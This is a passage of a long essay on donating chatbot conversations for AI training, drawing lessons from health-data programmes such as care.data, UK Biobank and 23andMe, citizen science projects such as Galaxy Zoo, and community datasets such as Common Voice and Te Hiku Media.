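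Respondents to a public consultation named administrative and legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to data altruism, followed by low trust and the difficulty of staying funded, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). In response, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would cut the rules by repealing the Data Governance Act and moving a shorter version of the altruism scheme into the Data Act. Registration would stay voluntary. The proposal would also remove the extensive reporting and transparency duties, according to Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus*. In its June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU also called the rulebook, the consent form and the duty on member states to have altruism policies "unnecessary regulation", and replaced the national registers with a single European one.

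Like the rest of the Omnibus, these changes still have to be negotiated with the European Parliament, where the political groups were far apart in early October, as Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

Shorter forms would help a small project but wouldn't pay its staff. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* argues that data altruism organisations mainly lack support from the Commission and the member states, which the proposal doesn't provide. The consultation partly supports this, since trust and money came second and third. A chat project that registered would gain a logo that hardly any donors would recognise, and it would still have to find its own funding. Dropping the reporting duties could make the logo less useful, because donors would find it harder to learn who had used their data.

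### Lawful collection without public trust

In 2013 NHS England launched care.data, a plan to copy patients' records from their family doctors (GPs), link them to hospital records and make them available for planning, research and other uses. A 2012 law let a national body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, collect the records without asking each patient, and patients who objected had to opt out. In *Lessons to be Learnt from Care.data*, Taylor (2014) treated care.data as a test of whether data protection law gives the public confidence.

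At first, the organisers thought a poster in each surgery would be enough to inform patients. The data protection regulator rejected this, according to *What actually happened with care.data?*, a history by medConfidential, which campaigned against the programme. In January 2014 the NHS sent leaflets to households instead. The leaflets didn't mention the name care.data or include a form for opting out, and many people said they never saw one.

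Newspapers then reported on earlier deals in which the NHS had supplied hospital data to outside organisations, including a body that represents actuaries. About 700,000 patients used an opt-out that was supposed to stop the Information Centre from passing on their identifiable data, but the Centre disregarded it until April 2016, according to The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared*. There were about 1.5 million opt-outs of all types. The government cancelled the programme in July 2016, before the national upload of GP records took place.

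*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) explains care.data's failure by distinguishing legal permission from a social licence, meaning the public's acceptance of an activity. An organisation can comply with every regulation and still lack this licence if it does something people don't expect of it. Patients tell a GP about their drinking or depression to get treatment, and they expect the GP to keep it private. Care.data changed what GPs did with that information, and the public wasn't convinced that the new uses would serve everyone. Better leaflets alone might not have fixed this. *Care.data and access to UK health records* (Presser, Hruskova and colleagues) recommends strong oversight of who buys the data, as well as clearer communication and consent rules.

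The NHS tried again in May 2021, when it announced that it would start collecting GP records on 1 July, with names and other direct identifiers replaced by codes. It again relied on an opt-out and didn't write to every patient. More than a million people opted out of wider NHS data sharing in June. In July the government postponed the collection indefinitely and set conditions for restarting it. Patients had to be able to opt out later and have their data deleted, researchers had to work in a secure environment, and the NHS had to run a proper information campaign. The organisers of care.data could have adopted most of these measures eight years earlier.

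About 97% of people in England never opted out of care.data. Some of them approved, but others had never heard of it, and the opt-out rate doesn't show how many were in each group. So a chat project shouldn't treat not opting out as support, and neither should the AI companies that train on chats by default. People turn to a chatbot for help, much as they turn to a GP, and may object to a later use of what they said even if the terms permit it. A project also has to act on refusals from its first day. Care.data ignored 700,000 of them, which gave its critics a better argument than anything in the original plan.

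### UK Biobank and the limits of vetting

UK Biobank resembles chat donation more closely, because its half a million participants chose to join. They gave broad consent for university and company researchers anywhere in the world to use their data for health-related research in the public interest.

According to a report by UK Biobank's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026), staff check that applicants are genuine researchers and that each project fits the consent participants gave. The researchers' institution then signs a contract, normally for three years, which forbids passing on the data and requires deleting it at the end. Researchers don't receive names, addresses or health service numbers.

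For twelve years, researchers downloaded participants' data to their own computers. About 700 institutions whose contracts have expired still haven't confirmed that they deleted it. Other researchers have published participants' records by accident, usually by including them with analysis code they posted on GitHub.

In mid-2024, UK Biobank began requiring new projects to work on its own online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still export their results, because journals require them, but no person or program checked what those results contained. In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. UK Biobank found three listings, one of which offered records on all 500,000 participants. The committee believes the sellers altered tables of participants' records,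 which let them export the tables as if they were results. The hospitals concerned said that in two of the cases, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account.

The committee believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and couldn't verify them. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings. Once UK Biobank knew of them, its analysts could trace the data to particular projects by comparing participant codes and other details with internal records. A chat project could make its copies traceable too by giving each approved team different donor numbers, though a careful thief would remove them.

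UK Biobank closed the platform to researchers on 23 April, as Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported the same day. In June it was still closed, pending a system for checking every file that leaves the platform. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and UK Biobank expects an automated system in early 2027. These estimates are for checking tables of numbers. Model weights would be even harder to check, and the committee warns that a model trained on participants' records could later reproduce them.

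Few participants have left so far. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 people, and by 22 May it had confirmed 158 withdrawals, or one in 2,700, with another 109 people undecided. Earlier news reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, and reports about insurance companies using it to 31. The committee found that timing caused the most dissatisfaction. Participants who heard of the listings from the news were shocked, and their tone improved after UK Biobank contacted them directly. But its emails began only on 28 April, two weeks after the tip-off, and the last letters went out on 7 May.

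A scheme like ShareLM, which doesn't ask for an email address, couldn't have written to its donors. Collecting contact details creates a new privacy risk, so a project would have to store them apart from the chats. But if a project has no contact details, its donors may first learn of a leak from a newspaper and have no way to judge whether it affects them.

### Telling donors that anonymity will fail

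The geneticist George Church started the Personal Genome Project at Harvard in 2005. Volunteers would publish their genomes and health information for anyone to use, and the project wouldn't guarantee their anonymity. In 2008 Jeantine Lunshof and colleagues called this open consent. They argued that researchers couldn't honestly promise privacy for data as distinctive as a genome, so they should tell people this and recruit those who accepted it.

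The consent form's examples of misuse included someone using a volunteer's genome to show that a relative wasn't the father of his child, or making synthetic DNA from it and leaving it at a crime scene. Before enrolling, volunteers had to pass a test on the project and its risks. This went much further than asking chat donors to say who will be able to read their chats.

In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, Akua Abu and Julia Winn showed that the warnings were justified. They took 579 public profiles that listed a date of birth, gender and postal code, and looked for the same combination in voter lists and other public records. They also searched the attached documents, since some volunteers had uploaded files containing their own names. This gave them names for 241 profiles, or 42%, without using anyone's DNA. When the project's staff checked the names, 84% were correct, or 97% allowing for nicknames.

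The volunteers had agreed to the risk of being identified, so identifying them broke no promise. But it could still harm them, and some of the risk was unnecessary. A full date of birth adds little to most genetic research, and giving only the year would have made matching much harder. Even if a chat project warns its donors, it should remove details that aren't needed for training.

Open consent also reduces enrollment. The project had hoped for 100,000 volunteers but had enrolled only a few thousand by the time of Sweeney's study. People willing to put their medical history online under these terms are probably unusual in other ways, which would worsen selection bias in a preference dataset. Open consent seems suitable for a small collection of public chats but not for a dataset meant to represent most users.

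### When the organisation closes

Donors choose an organisation as well as a purpose, and the organisation may not last. In the spring of 2025, the operators of two genetic databases faced this problem and dealt with it in opposite ways.

openSNP, a volunteer-run website founded in 2011, let people who had taken a commercial DNA test publish their results for anyone to download. At the end of March 2025, one of its founders, Bastian Greshake Tzovaras, announced that it would close a month later and delete its data. He no longer believed that the benefits justified the risks, given the rise of authoritarian governments and the collapse of 23andMe, the company that had tested many of the site's users. The deletion protected donors from future visitors to the site. It couldn't affect the copies that researchers and strangers had been downloading for 14 years.

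23andMe, which sold DNA tests to the public, had filed for bankruptcy that month. More than 80% of its customers had agreed to let it use their data for research, and their data was now among its most valuable assets. The company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer customers' data in a sale or bankruptcy. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. More than two dozen states had sued to stop a sale without each customer's consent, but the court approved TTAM's purchase in June. The new owner agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

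By June, before the winner was known, 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data, encouraged by officials such as California's attorney general. The table compares this with the British cases.

| Event | People who opted out or left | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| care.data, 2013–16 | 1.5 million opt-outs | 3% of people in England |
| GP records plan, June 2021 | More than 1 million | 2% of people in England |
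| UK Biobank listings, to 22 May 2026 | 158 | 0.04% of those it contacted |
| 23andMe bankruptcy, to June 2025 | 1.9 million | 15% of customers |

These were different decisions, so the shares are only a rough comparison. Still, almost everyone stayed in UK Biobank after its data was offered for sale to strangers, while 23andMe's customers left in large numbers over a change of owner. UK Biobank is a charity whose participants joined to help research, and it could tell them that the listings contained no names. 23andMe's customers had bought a product, had lived through a large data breach in 2023, and didn't know who would own their DNA data next.

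A chat project should decide what will happen to its logs if it closes before it accepts the first one. It could name a successor, such as a university archive, and require deletion if the successor refuses. Its legal form matters, since a company's creditors can demand the sale of its assets, while a charity or trust can often restrict what a new holder may do. The project also needs to set aside money for an orderly closure, because deleting data, notifying donors and answering their questions all take staff.

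### Gift or payment?

Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, thanked its participants for a "precious gift". People have debated for half a century, mostly over blood donation, whether payment spoils such gifts.

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where hospitals bought much of their blood. He argued that paying for blood attracted people who had a reason to hide an illness, so more patients caught hepatitis from transfusions. He also argued that it made other people less willing to give, because something with a price no longer felt like a gift. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that Titmuss had shown little evidence for the second claim, and that anyone who prefers to give blood can still do so if a hospital starts buying it.

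Later experiments gave each of them some support. In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked people to take the health examination required to become a blood donor. Their 2008 paper reports that 52% of women agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered 50 kronor, about $7. When women could give the 50 kronor to charity, 53% agreed. Men's decisions didn't change significantly.

In the United States, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross and offered gift cards to some of nearly 100,000 past donors. The cards increased donations, and larger amounts increased them more, although some of the extra donors would otherwise have given at another blood drive nearby. The same researchers reviewed other field studies in 2013 and found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations, generally without making the blood less safe. A small payment can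 put some people off, but rewards usually increase donations, at least of blood.

Titmuss's worry about quality is more serious for chats than for blood, because a laboratory can test blood for hepatitis but nobody can test whether a complaint in a chat was sincere. If a project paid for each conversation, people could produce hundreds in an evening or have another chatbot write them. Paying each person a fixed sum removes most of this incentive. The project could also accept only conversations from before it announced the payment, since donors can't have written those for the money. It would still have to guard against forged files.

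Payment could also improve the sample. Unpaid projects attract enthusiasts, and a modest fee may persuade a busy nurse who doesn't care about open models. But a large fee may lead someone short of money to hand over chats she would prefer to keep private. Letting donors choose between a small fee and a gift to charity, as in Sweden, would be cheap to try, but nobody seems to have tested it for chatbot conversations.

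Donors may care as much about whether other people profit from their data as about whether they do themselves. In 2018 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline invested $300 million in 23andMe and gained access to its research data, which came from customers who had paid for their own tests. Companies can also build paid products with a free, open dataset. A project that appeals to generosity should disclose this when it asks for data, because donors who find out later may feel that someone has sold their gift.

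### Where the comparison breaks down

Most health databases store facts in fixed fields, such as blood pressure or a diagnosis code, so staff can decide field by field what is safe to release. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and the free text in doctors' notes because they could identify people. A chat log is entirely free text, so under UK Biobank's rules researchers would never receive the tenant's letter, let alone a year of her conversations. This is the strongest reason to doubt that UK Biobank's methods would protect chat donors as well as they protect its own participants.

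Donated genomes and donated chats can both expose people other than the donor. A genome reveals something about the donor's parents, siblings and children, and researchers can explain beforehand what that is. But a chat might include a brother's cancer, a manager's affair or a neighbour's debts. Because nobody can predict whom a chat will mention, a general warning on a consent form doesn't cover the risk, and someone has to read the text.

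Health-data projects and chat projects differ less than it seems in their ability to recall what they have shared. UK Biobank and openSNP can't retrieve every copy of their data, just as a chat project can't retrieve a published model. But the research produces different things. A medical study usually ends in averages and estimates that reveal nothing about any one participant, so a person who withdraws can leave them in place without worry. A model may contain a donor's own words, and people will keep using it to produce new text for purposes she didn't choose.

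Health research also has institutions that developed over decades, often in response to scandals. An ethics committee can reject a study before it begins. UK Biobank has separate committees for access and ethics, plus a panel of participants that it consulted within days of the April leak. A university that collects chats has an ethics board, but a group of volunteers building an open model may not. The group could set up a small panel that includes donors and give it the power to refuse a release, though the panel's authority would end at publication.

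The benefits are easier to see in health research too. A woman whose brother has bowel cancer can imagine a better treatment for it, and she may accept some risk to her privacy in return. A chatbot that didn't open with survival rates would also have helped her, but that is a smaller benefit to ask people to take risks for. Chat projects are faster, though. UK Biobank's participants joined between 2006 and 2010, and researchers couldn't apply for the data until 2012. A chat project that retrains its model every few months could show her within the year how the new version answers the question she asked.

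## What does citizen science teach about running such a project?

Citizen science volunteers do part of the research themselves, rather than only providing data as health-data donors do. A chat project needs this kind of help too, to rate replies, check labels and look for names that a redaction program missed.

Since 2007, Galaxy Zoo has shown volunteers pictures of galaxies and asked them what shape each one is. It is now part of Zooniverse, a website that hosts many similar projects. The organisers can't know whether a particular volunteer is right, so they show each picture to many people. In the first round, the average galaxy received 38 classifications, according to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011).

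### Combining many people's answers

Suppose a galaxy is either spiral or smooth, and five volunteers who are each right 80% of the time judge it independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

The majority answer of five volunteers who are each right 80% of the time is as reliable as one expert who is right 94% of the time. This works only if volunteers are right more often than not. If each were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time. They also have to make different mistakes. Distant galaxies tend to look smooth because the images don't show their finer features, so volunteers often misjudge them in the same way, and asking forty people instead of five doesn't help.

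A chat project could use majority votes to decide whether a program has correctly spotted a complaint, or whether a redacted chat still names someone. But votes can't settle how stern the tenant's letter to her landlord should be, because she wanted a letter for a landlord she gets on with. Adding voters only makes it more certain what most people prefer. If 60% of people would prefer the stern letter, a majority of five randomly chosen people will pick it 68% of the time, and a majority of a thousand almost always will.

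### Careless volunteers and unusual ones

Galaxy Zoo's organisers have sometimes given less weight to volunteers who often disagree with everyone else. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) describes how they score each vote for consistency. Suppose 70% of people call a galaxy smooth, 20% say it has features and 10% say it is a star. Someone who answers "smooth" agrees with 70% of people about the first option, with the 80% who also rejected the second, and with the 90% who also rejected the third, for an average of 0.80. Someone who answers "star" scores 0.40. A volunteer's weight $w$ depends on $\bar k$, the average of all their scores:

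$$w = \min\!\left(1,\ (\bar k/0.6)^{8.5}\right)$$

Anyone who averages at least 0.6 gets a full vote. Someone who averages 0.5 gets 0.21 of a vote, and someone who averages 0.4 gets 0.03. The organisers then recalculate everyone's scores with the new weights.

Galaxy Zoo 2 weighted its volunteers' votes, but about 95% of volunteers kept a full vote, according to *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021). Most of the effect came from reducing the weight of a few people who kept answering "artifact", meaning that the picture showed a fault instead of a galaxy. That answer took them straight to the next picture, so they could submit a great many. For a later round called Cosmic Dawn, the organisers added follow-up questions to this answer to learn more about the faults. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) reports that volunteers also stopped using the answer to rush through pictures. Weighting would have affected only 0.8%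 of logged-in volunteers, so the team dropped it. A chat project could similarly ask what was wrong after each thumbs-down, which would discourage careless ratings and make honest ones more useful.

Weighting volunteers by consistency would seriously damage preference data. Suppose 70% of volunteers like stern letters and 30% like friendly ones. Someone who always picks the friendly letter from a pair gets a consistency score of 0.3, which leaves her with about 1/360 of a vote. Someone who clicks at random averages 0.5 and keeps about a fifth of a vote, so the formula gives a careless rater far more weight than a sincere one with unusual tastes.

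Test questions avoid this problem as long as they have clear right answers. *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) asked people which pictures resembled a reference picture, and sometimes included the reference picture itself among the choices. Anyone who missed it was probably not paying attention. A chat project could ask raters to compare a good reply with one in the wrong language.

Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, asks volunteers to look for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. It uses test images to measure how each volunteer tends to err. Suppose one picture in ten shows a lens. If an enthusiastic volunteer says yes to 90% of lenses and 40% of other pictures, her yes raises the probability of a lens from 10% to 20%. If a cautious volunteer says yes to 60% of lenses and 2% of other pictures, his yes raises it to 77%. Similarly,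 a thumbs-up from a donor who approves of nearly everything is less informative than one from a donor who rarely approves, and developers can see how often each donor approves from their past ratings.

Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, describe a round in which 769 volunteers graded candidate lenses as definite, probable, possible or not lenses. When a picture clearly showed no lens, 1.9 volunteer judgements were worth one from a researcher. Volunteers disagreed much more about the doubtful cases, but so did the researchers, whose average grade served as the right answer. Astronomers expect to check many of these grades against better measurements in a few years, which will never be possible for judgements about the proper tone of a letter.

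### Fewer votes on more items

Projects that train a model may need fewer votes per item. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, asked for five votes each on most of their 114,000 galaxies, compared with the 40 or so that Galaxy Zoo had usually collected. They expected a model to learn more from many galaxies with rough labels than from a few with precise ones, though they didn't test this. They collected 25 votes each on another 3,500 galaxies to measure the model's accuracy. A chat project could divide its volunteers' time similarly, with one or two ratings for each training example and many more for each test example.

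Their model also predicts what share of volunteers would give each answer, usually to within 10 percentage points. A reward model trained this way could predict that 60% of people would choose the stern letter, which keeps the information about disagreement that a majority vote would discard.

### Who does the work, and who gets the credit

A few people usually do most of the work. In the Cosmic Dawn round, 18% of logged-in volunteers made 80% of the logged-in classifications, and in an earlier round 9% did. In *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* (2026), 2,197 of 5,286 users classified fewer than ten galaxies, while 667 classified more than 100. This imbalance is often an advantage when classifying galaxies. Holloway and colleagues found that volunteers who had judged more test images gave more informative answers, partly because they had learned from the feedback. But a model trained on preference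 data would pick up the tastes of the busiest contributors. This is a reason to limit how much each donor can give, in addition to protecting against malicious contributions.

The Cosmic Dawn organisers saw a burst of activity when they announced a tool for exploring the images, but press releases had little effect. Activity also rose near the end, when a progress bar was almost full and a program was sorting the plainest galaxies so that volunteers saw more interesting ones. Nobody ran an experiment, so any link between these events and the activity is a guess. People who donate existing chats have already done the work, so they need less encouragement to keep going than the galaxy volunteers. A project mainly has to persuade them once, but it will need committed volunteers to check labels.

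In 2015 the European Citizen Science Association published ten principles for citizen science projects. They have no legal force, but they set out what volunteers can reasonably expect. Under the principles, a project should have a genuine scientific purpose and benefit the volunteers as well as the researchers. Volunteers should hear how researchers used their data, receive credit in the results, and be able to help with more than one stage of the research. Projects should also publish their data unless privacy or security prevents it, and evaluate how participants found the experience.

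For chat donors, feedback might be a message saying that a new version of the model no longer opens with survival rates when someone asks about a sick relative. Credit is harder to give. Space Warps lists its volunteers by name in an appendix to its paper, but publishing names alongside private chats would make the donors easier to identify. A project could name only donors who ask for it, and only if there are so many donors that the list wouldn't much narrow a search for who wrote a particular chat.

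### Common Voice and second thoughts about openness

Mozilla's Common Voice is the closest parallel in AI. Since 2017, volunteers have read sentences aloud and checked one another's recordings so that anyone can build speech software with them. By late 2025 it had more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), which gives the number of contributors as both 750,000 and over a million. Common Voice also offers some contributors money for recording and outreach if they apply, according to Mozilla's *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025*. Because volunteers mostly read sentences that someone else has supplied, they reveal little about themselves beyond their voices.

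Mozilla released the recordings under CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without giving credit. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that as generative AI spread, some communities began to ask who benefited from their recordings. Some still wanted full openness, while others wanted more control or payment.

Mozilla responded by setting up the Mozilla Data Collective, which it officially launched in November 2025. Organisations upload datasets and choose the terms. They can give a dataset to everyone, restrict it to research or to certain regions, or charge for it. The uploader keeps the whole fee, and the buyer pays the Collective another 5%. By May 2026, the Collective had become a separate British company with a social mission, and more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets, according to the Mozilla Foundation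 (2026). It had also added a way for uploaders to approve each applicant, but payments hadn't started.

None of this affects recordings that have already been released. Common Voice itself still uses CC0, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. Mozilla told volunteers in 2025 that older versions would stay on the Common Voice website, but according to a Mozilla Foundation notice, the datasets have been available since October 2025 only through the Collective, to people who open an account and accept its terms. A chat project should offer donors a choice of terms before the first upload and tell them which terms it may change later.

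Giving donors a wide choice can exclude some users of the data, though. In the Swiss experiment, most of the people who could set limits allowed only academic use, which would keep a company building an open model from using their chats.

### The dispute at iNaturalist

iNaturalist's members turned against an AI project before anyone had built it. The non-profit runs a site where people post photographs of plants and animals and help one another identify them. On 10 June 2025, it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to develop a generative AI tool that would explain how to tell species apart. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that the tool seemed likely to draw on tips members had written in their comments. Members objected to the energy it would use, the mistakes it might make and the harm it could do to professional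 taxonomists. Some threatened to delete their accounts.

The site's director, Scott Loarie, apologised for how it had communicated the news. In iNaturalist's *What is this*, he told members that Google would get nothing in return except credit for supporting the site, and that the grant required only a demonstration. The organisation also promised not to give Google special access to members' data.

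iNaturalist then built the demonstration separately from the main site, using only comments from people who had agreed. It reports that 28 volunteers and four staff members had written about 1.27 million comments between them. The team removed short comments and dropped species with fewer than 50 comments or fewer than three commenters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote summaries for 150 species, with links to the source comments.

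Some members liked the result, and one fly expert found the summaries clearer than the original comments. Another contributor found that the tool had applied their advice on garter snakes too broadly. They had mentioned a red head, which is typical in coastal California, but garter snakes on the east coast look quite different. A chatbot could misapply the tenant's correction in the same way by writing friendly letters to every landlord.

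Asking for consent didn't end the dispute. In *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise*, members wanted to know whether later versions would also use only volunteered comments, and one still planned to leave. iNaturalist might have avoided much of the dispute by asking a few dozen members to try the idea before it announced the grant. A chat project that takes money from an AI company should tell donors what the company will and won't receive before they read about the grant elsewhere.

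### Speech data under Māori control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's far north, collected speech on its community's own terms from the start. It is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how it gathered more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days and used them to build the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori. The system now recognises Māori with 92% accuracy, and speech mixing Māori and English with 82%, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

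Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, allows use only to benefit the Māori people. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), staff members argue that community control also improves the technology, because leadership by speakers of the language reduces bias and inaccurate data. They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the speed of the collection suggests that people will give a lot to an organisation they already trust.

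The licence can't protect Māori speech that companies find elsewhere. In 2023 Te Hiku staff criticised OpenAI for training its speech recogniser, Whisper, on Māori speech from the web. Chatbot users have no equivalent of an iwi to hold their data for them. A tenants' union or a language society could hold its members' chats and let them vote on who may use the data, but most donors don't belong to any group that could do this.

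### When closed companies use the data too

If anyone can download the tenant's chat, so can OpenAI and Google. Volunteers who wanted to help open models might also improve closed ones.

A project can accept this as a consequence of openness. Google's copy leaves the original available to everyone else, and Google already has far more conversations than a donation project is likely to collect. A public dataset should therefore help developers who have no chats of their own more than it helps Google. I find this persuasive for ordinary English chats, but less so for data that is scarce everywhere. A company with plenty of English chats may have few in Hausa, and a donated Hausa collection could be worth as much to it as to an open developer.

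Conditional licences are meant to keep closed companies out or make them contribute something in return. A non-commercial licence excludes large companies, but also small ones that build on open models. A share-alike licence could require anyone who trains on the chats to release the model's weights, which would suit an open project better. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which Mozilla mentioned to its volunteers as an option, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere.

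Such conditions are hard to enforce. Outsiders rarely know what a closed model was trained on, and it isn't clear that a developer always needs a copyright licence to train on text. A project can require companies to sign a contract before they download the chats, but the contract won't bind someone who gets a copy from a third party.

Donors could also sell their chats on a marketplace planned by Open WebUI, a popular program for using both open and closed models. Many people run the program on their own machines, so the marketplace could reach conversations with open models that the models' developers never see. Open WebUI's *Source real agent trajectories, on your spec* invites buyers to describe the chats they need, and the country, job and experience of the people who should supply them. Nothing leaves a user's installation by default. According to Open WebUI's *Get paid for the AI work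 you have already done*, contributors will choose what to share after seeing who wants the data, how much the buyer will pay, and how and for how long the buyer may use it.

In August 2026, contributors could join a waiting list, but Open WebUI hadn't published any rates. Under the plan, sellers learn more about how their data is used than most chatbot users do. But buyers don't have to make the chats public, so a closed company could outbid an open developer and keep the chats to itself. If Titmuss was right about blood, offering money might also put off some people who would have given their chats for free.

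### Donors who bargain as a group

One person can't influence an AI company by withholding her chats, but a large group might. Partly for this reason, *Data Flywheels and Public AI* (Vincent, 2025) proposes public "data flywheels". In a data flywheel, people's use of a product generates data that improves it, which attracts more users. Companies like OpenAI already have one, and Vincent wants a public version that contributors join by choice.

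*Flywheel design space*, a book chapter, compares ways to collect data from users. An ordinary company app could store every chat in a private database with no effort from users, but they would have little idea what it was collecting. Contributors could instead edit a public collection by hand, as people edit Wikipedia. That would be transparent, but most people would find it too difficult.

Vincent prefers an app that keeps chats unshared by default and has a simple button that adds a chat to a public repository on the user's behalf. His first version asks for "good chats" and "fail chats", which developers can use to test models right away and to train them once there are enough. The tenant could submit her exchange as a failure because of the stern letter, and explain what went wrong.

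Each contribution would include its source, its licence and the donor's wishes about AI use. *Flywheels and Bargaining Power*, another chapter, argues that these details would let donors act together. They could copy Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges large companies for a premium service although Wikipedia's content is free. They could also go on strike. Contributors might keep using the chatbot but stop labelling its failures, or speakers of a rare language might hold back new chats until developers agreed to fund their work. Because the app shares nothing by default, donors would only have to stop pressing the button.

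Vincent acknowledges that a strike can't recall chats already released under CC0 or CC BY, or prevent people from copying them. I think a more serious weakness is that a strike would hurt open developers first. OpenAI receives new conversations every day whether or not anyone donates, while an open developer that depended on the flywheel would lose its supply. The threat is most credible from people whose data no company can easily get elsewhere, such as speakers of a rare language.

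### Giving data to a competitor

Users who dislike a company can also help its rivals by giving them data, which Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht called Conscious Data Contribution in 2021. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Libon, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested whether communities could do this by pooling a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

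Four sets of test questions stood in for four communities, and no real donors took part. Three sets were multiple-choice, one each on mathematics, common sense and elementary science. The fourth had true-or-false questions that took several steps to work out. Llama 3 70B answered all the questions and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, T5-base, on the answers for one community or a pair of communities.

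Every community did better on its own questions when it trained with a partner than when it trained alone. The largest gain the researchers report is 0.55, for mathematics paired with science. They call it an improvement in accuracy but don't give a unit, and a rise of 55 percentage points would be very surprising for a model this small. The direction of the result is therefore more informative than its size.

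Pooling data also did not reliably help every community. Models trained only on multiple-choice questions got none of the true-or-false questions right, and vice versa. The researchers then trained models on 16 combinations of common-sense and true-or-false questions, using between a quarter and all of each set. More data generally raised average accuracy, and the common-sense questions raised it faster, but accuracy for whichever community did worst did not steadily improve. A donation project could run into the same problem if it judged its model by average accuracy across users, because the average can rise while the model still fails one group of donors.

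Reasoning summarized in at most 280 characters worked about as well as long explanations, which is encouraging for privacy because donors could leave out more of the original text.

With a closed model, donors would first have to obtain the reasoning. Libon and colleagues argue that it counts as the user's personal data under European and Quebec law, so users have a right to take it elsewhere. But as with ChatGPT's replies, the European right to data portability may not cover it, and the company's terms may forbid using it as training data. The researchers add that companies could alter their models' output to make it less useful for training, but haven't tested the effect.

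The experiment also measured only how well a small model could copy a larger one's answers. Nobody objected to an answer or said what they would have preferred, so the experiment doesn't show whether communities would benefit from pooling their corrections. To find out, researchers could collect corrections from real groups, such as tenants and nurses, train a separate model for each group and one on the combined corrections, and let each group choose between its own model and the shared one.
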